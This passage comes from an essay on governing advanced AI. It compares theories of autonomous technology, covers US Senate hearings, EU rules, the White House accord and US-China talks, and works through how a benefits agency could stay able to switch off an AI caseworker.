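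Researchers could also test how strong the competitive pressure is by following countries that require a person to make certain decisions, such as denying a benefit or firing a weapon. If those countries keep up with their rivals, the pressure to remove people from decisions is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. If they fall behind and repeal the rules even though most voters still want them, that would be strong evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

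## What would each account recommend for governing advanced AI?

Each account of autonomous technology suggests its own remedy for AI, but people who believe the outcome is inevitable may reject most of these remedies before comparing them. Legislators who believe this are unlikely to try keeping people in charge of certain decisions, and their country can't find out whether it can tolerate the drawbacks unless they try.

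### Does talk of inevitability narrow the options?

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped statements from the hearings by theme and found three recurring beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies serve the national interest by building it.

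Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, gave the clearest sign of narrowed options when he said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". Two of the hearing's witnesses had signed an open letter asking for one. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself", which would leave the training of models unregulated.

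Leach goes too far in concluding that Blumenthal would not consider limiting the companies' power. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a licence from an independent body. So his belief ruled out a pause, but not regulation in general. He also based that belief on competition rather than fate. He compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, and having more of them might change how the companies compete.

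It is also unclear who persuaded whom. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image two hearings earlier. Leach coded the testimony alone, does not report how often each theme came up, and gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's case, which describes AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that strict rules could stall it. Both claims could be true if AI will arrive somewhere whatever the United States does, but strict American rules would affect which country gets it first. This depends on how close America's rivals are, and legislators can ask for evidence of that.

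Industry leaders differ in how they talk about AI. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) labelled individual sentences in 14 articles, blog posts and book chapters by seven AI executives and investors. Ten of the texts combined the promise of a much better future with a description of technology as the essential, primary or inevitable engine of progress. We can't tell how many of the ten treated technology's course as fixed, because the category also covers texts that only call technology the main cause of progress. In his manifesto, Marc Andreessen acknowledged no concerns about AI, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft wrote about how society could keep control of it. Pérez-Urbina used only two texts per author, left out speeches and social media, and did not measure any effect on policy.

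Government policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany also present AI as inevitable, according to a comparison cited in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025). Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that people who fear AI also treat its course as predetermined, which again narrows the choice of policies. One of their own examples, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not fit this claim well. The institute warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, but it wants governments to halt or strictly limit AI development, which would make no sense if the outcome were already fixed.

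The belief that AI is inevitable may still be true even if the people who promote it gain from it. But these studies give legislators a reason to ask anyone who holds it who would build AI if their own country held back, and where the builders would get the chips and money. The belief can also help make itself true, as when two states adopt a weapon only because each expects the other to.

### Renouncing powers and testing dependence

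In essays published around 1980, Ellul called for an ethic of "non-power", in which people agree not to do everything they are able to do. A cautious company holds a model back until it is safe, whereas Ellul would have people give up some powers even when using them is safe and profitable. He thought the habit of doing whatever is possible bound people to technique. A school that followed his advice might refuse to let AI mark essays, even if it marked them as well as teachers do.

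European law already contains something close to this. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems for social scoring, which rate people by their behaviour and treat them worse for it in unrelated areas of life. It has also banned systems that read the emotions of employees and pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Both bans apply however accurate the system is. But these powers are fairly easy to give up, because no country needs them to win a war. A government that renounced AI for defending its computer networks would take a much bigger risk on behalf of citizens who may not share Ellul's ethic.

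Winner compared technologies to laws, so on his account, governments should decide on them in the same way, with a published proposal, hearings for the people affected and a recorded vote. Companies release new AI models every few months, too often for a legislature to vote on each one, but it could vote on kinds of use, such as whether a welfare agency may let AI refuse a claim. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner also suggested that non-experts should be able to understand a technology, that it should be easy to change, and that people should think less of it the more dependence it creates. Large AI models do badly on the first standard because even their developers can't fully explain how they reach an answer.

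Winner's most original proposal, which he called epistemological Luddism, was to take a technology out of use to learn from its absence. The Luddites of 1811 broke machines to put pressure on employers, whereas Winner wanted groups to agree in advance to do without some system for a time and record the needs, habits and discomforts that emerged. He thought one simple way to do this was to leave a broken system unrepaired. People could then ask which of the recorded needs they wanted to keep and which they had acquired only by using the system.

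Something like this experiment happened unintentionally in Italy in the spring of 2023, when an order from the data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. But Italians' use of tools to bypass the block also increased, so output may have recovered because programmers could manage without ChatGPT or only because they had regained access to it.

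A test could separate the two. An organisation could switch off the AI tools in randomly chosen offices for a month and compare errors and delays with those in other offices. It could also ask staff which tasks nobody had missed. A month would probably be long enough to stop people from saving up work until the tools came back. The first tests should not take place in intensive care units, and a month-long test would not show what happens over ten years, as experienced staff retire.

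### Acting before anyone knows the harm

If the main problem is lock-in, governments should act early, but while a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His example is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

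Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that make mistakes easy to discover and correct, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. For an organisation that buys AI, this could mean storing its data in a form that other suppliers' systems can read, using more than one supplier, and keeping staff who can do the work without AI.

These precautions cost money and may never be needed. Suppose that abandoning a system would cost 100 without preparation and 20 with it, and that preparation costs 5. Preparation saves 80 if the organisation has to abandon the system, so it is worth paying for if the chance of that is greater than 5 in 80, or 6.25 per cent. Few organisations could honestly give a lower estimate for a technology changing as quickly as AI.

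The dilemma is less severe for some of AI's dangers. Before releasing a model, developers can test whether it can hack into computers, but they can't test whether courts or schools will still be able to work without it in 2040. Institutions can also lose the ability to stop using AI without anyone deciding that they should, because every year some of the people who remember the old method leave.

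### Changing payoffs, contesting designs, or speeding up

Dafoe's account suggests that appeals for restraint will do little while competition rewards whoever goes fastest. Governments would have to agree to change those rewards, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying. The largest AI training runs are hard to hide because they need enormous data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. A limit on chips alone would therefore permit more capable systems each year unless governments lowered it.

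Social constructivists would ask who takes part in designing AI and who owns it. The list of 21 witnesses at the Senate hearings includes technology executives, publishers' representatives, academics and a state election official, but nobody from a trade union. One remedy is to give workers a say before their employer installs a system, as the union had at Kongsberg. The Distributed AI Research Institute, whose research philosophy Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, wants the communities that AI affects to help design it and to be free to refuse it. Such rights are most useful when several designs work about equally well, and would help less if a rival country's choice left only one design that could keep up.

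Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize would speed AI up instead. Even if full automation is inevitable, as they argue, their advice to hurry doesn't follow. Suppose that AI would bring the same benefit every year for the next century, but has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe at the outset that destroys all of it. Building it now gives an expected 90 years of benefit. Waiting a year leaves at most 99 years, but waiting is still better if the extra year of safety work cuts the risk to below about 9.1 per cent. The case for speed therefore depends on how much safer a delay would make AI.

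### What do the current rules reach?

Five instruments that governments and companies had adopted or promised by early December 2026 suggest which of these diagnoses they have acted on.

| Instrument | Force | Status | Cause it mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Binding | Enforceable since August 2026 | Competition between companies |
| Illinois's audit law | Binding | Limited to one state's authority | Competition between companies |
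| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Distrust between companies |
| White House accord | Voluntary | First deadline on 31 December | Weak checks inside companies |
| US-China dialogue | Voluntary | Under way, without a major breakthrough | Distrust between states |

The European Union has the strongest powers. The European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind chatbots. It can also test these models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Because every company that sells in Europe faces the same rules, a company that takes precautions loses less ground to competitors that don't. The powers are weaker over models that a company uses only in its own research, which is where AI speeds up its own development.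 Illinois's law requires outside audits, but its future is uncertain because President Trump told the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

In his September essay, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This could make a later agreement to slow down easier, because a company that offers to slow down if its rivals do needs a way to know whether they have. But a company could ask the evaluators to leave just when they found something serious.

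Six companies signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, each company should have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called this approach "self-policing".

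The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. A company that spends little on these measures still gains an advantage over one that carries them out well, so the accord leaves the competitive pressure much as it was. The text allows that its measures may become law, which would change that. A federal task force also has 120 days, ending in early February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

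The agreement between the United States and China addresses the rivalry between states. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would begin a formal dialogue by November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says he expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They have also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The presidents promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times,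 *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

Talking can help if each country would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, but it helps much less if each would rather pull ahead. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve America's lead, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting his government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. This suggests that, at least for now, each would rather pull ahead. Early Cold War channels offer a modest precedent. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 that limited no weapons, and they first agreed to limit their strategic missiles nine years later.

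None of the five instruments does much about lock-in or reverse adaptation in the organisations that use AI. EU rules for high-risk systems will do more, since they require records and human oversight when AI helps decide who gets public benefits, but legislators have postponed those requirements until December 2027. Until then, an agency that wants to be able to reverse a decision to use AI will mostly have to make its own arrangements for doing so.

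### A benefits agency that can still go back

Suppose a benefits agency has 200 caseworkers who each decide 500 claims a year, or 100,000 in total. The agency buys an AI caseworker that could handle every claim, and the finance ministry expects savings on salaries.

The agency first has to decide how many staff to keep. Suppose it keeps 40, who decide a randomly chosen fifth of all claims without seeing the AI's answer. This keeps them in practice, and because the claims are chosen at random, the agency can compare their decisions with the AI's.

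Now suppose the agency has to switch the AI off. If each experienced caseworker can train two newcomers in six months on top of normal work, the 40 become 120 after half a year, and the agency can be back to 200 by the end of the year. By then, about 60,000 undecided claims will have piled up, roughly seven months' worth. If the agency had kept only 5 caseworkers, it would need two years to get back to 200, and the backlog would reach 150,000. Thousands of people would be waiting for rent money, so the agency would probably leave the AI on, whatever was wrong with it.

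Keeping 40 caseworkers also lets the agency take back some decisions from the AI. If the AI would refuse a fifth of the claims, the caseworkers could decide all of those while the AI went on approving the rest. The agency would pay some people who weren't entitled to the money, but the AI could no longer refuse anyone on its own.

The **records** need to include the evidence and reasons for each decision, in files the agency can read without the supplier's software. Otherwise new caseworkers would have to start thousands of cases again. The agency should also write down what it considers a good decision before the AI arrives. After five years, staff may think a good decision is one the AI would have made, or one it made quickly, and the original statement would give them another standard. This is the nearest thing to a safeguard against reverse adaptation, though later managers could rewrite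 it.

The budget is probably the hardest part to protect. The 40 salaries will look wasteful in every year when nothing goes wrong. If the finance ministry has already spent the savings elsewhere, the agency won't be able to hire anyone in an emergency. The agency therefore needs a recruitment reserve that the ministry can't quietly take back, and its managers should subtract the cost of that reserve when they first estimate the AI's savings.

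The agency also needs legal rights against its supplier. The contract should let it leave without a penalty, take its data, and keep the old version running during the changeover. Claimants need rights too, including a human decision on request and an appeal to a body that doesn't use the same system.

Australia's experience with a much simpler system shows why claimants' rights matter. From 2016 its welfare agency used an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to claim back money from people it said had been overpaid. The method spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for many people with irregular work. Critics soon pointed out the error, and the agency had plenty of information that something was wrong, but it took a claimant's lawsuit to end the scheme in late 2019, when the government conceded that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.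 In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$721 million.

These arrangements can also decay without anyone noticing, so the agency should test them. Once a year it could run Winner's experiment in a few offices and see whether the remaining caseworkers can find the records, apply the rules and pay people on time.

### Does regulation become one more technique?

Ellul would probably have been unimpressed by these measures, because auditors, evaluators, reserves and annual tests all count as technique by his definition. He might have added that they make AI safer to use and so help it to spread.

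He would have a point about audits. A company that knows what an auditor measures can work on that and neglect the rest, as law schools did with their rankings. The accord also lets each company hire its own auditor. A welfare minister who might have hesitated to let AI decide claims may well agree once she sees a plan for switching it off.

But Ellul's own remedy needs technique too. If several countries renounced a kind of AI model, each would want to verify that the others had done so, which takes inspectors, records and tests. Ellul himself also took part in organised opposition in the 1970s, when he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau campaigned through a committee against the French government's plans to develop the Aquitaine coast for tourism.

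It therefore seems more useful to ask what a rule makes people give up than whether it counts as technique. The European ban on reading employees' emotions takes a power away from employers, including those who would find it efficient. A rule that only requires companies to document their models takes away very little. An audit limits a company if it leads the company to abandon a profitable model. But if every audit ends in a small repair and a release on schedule, Ellul's description will fit audits well.
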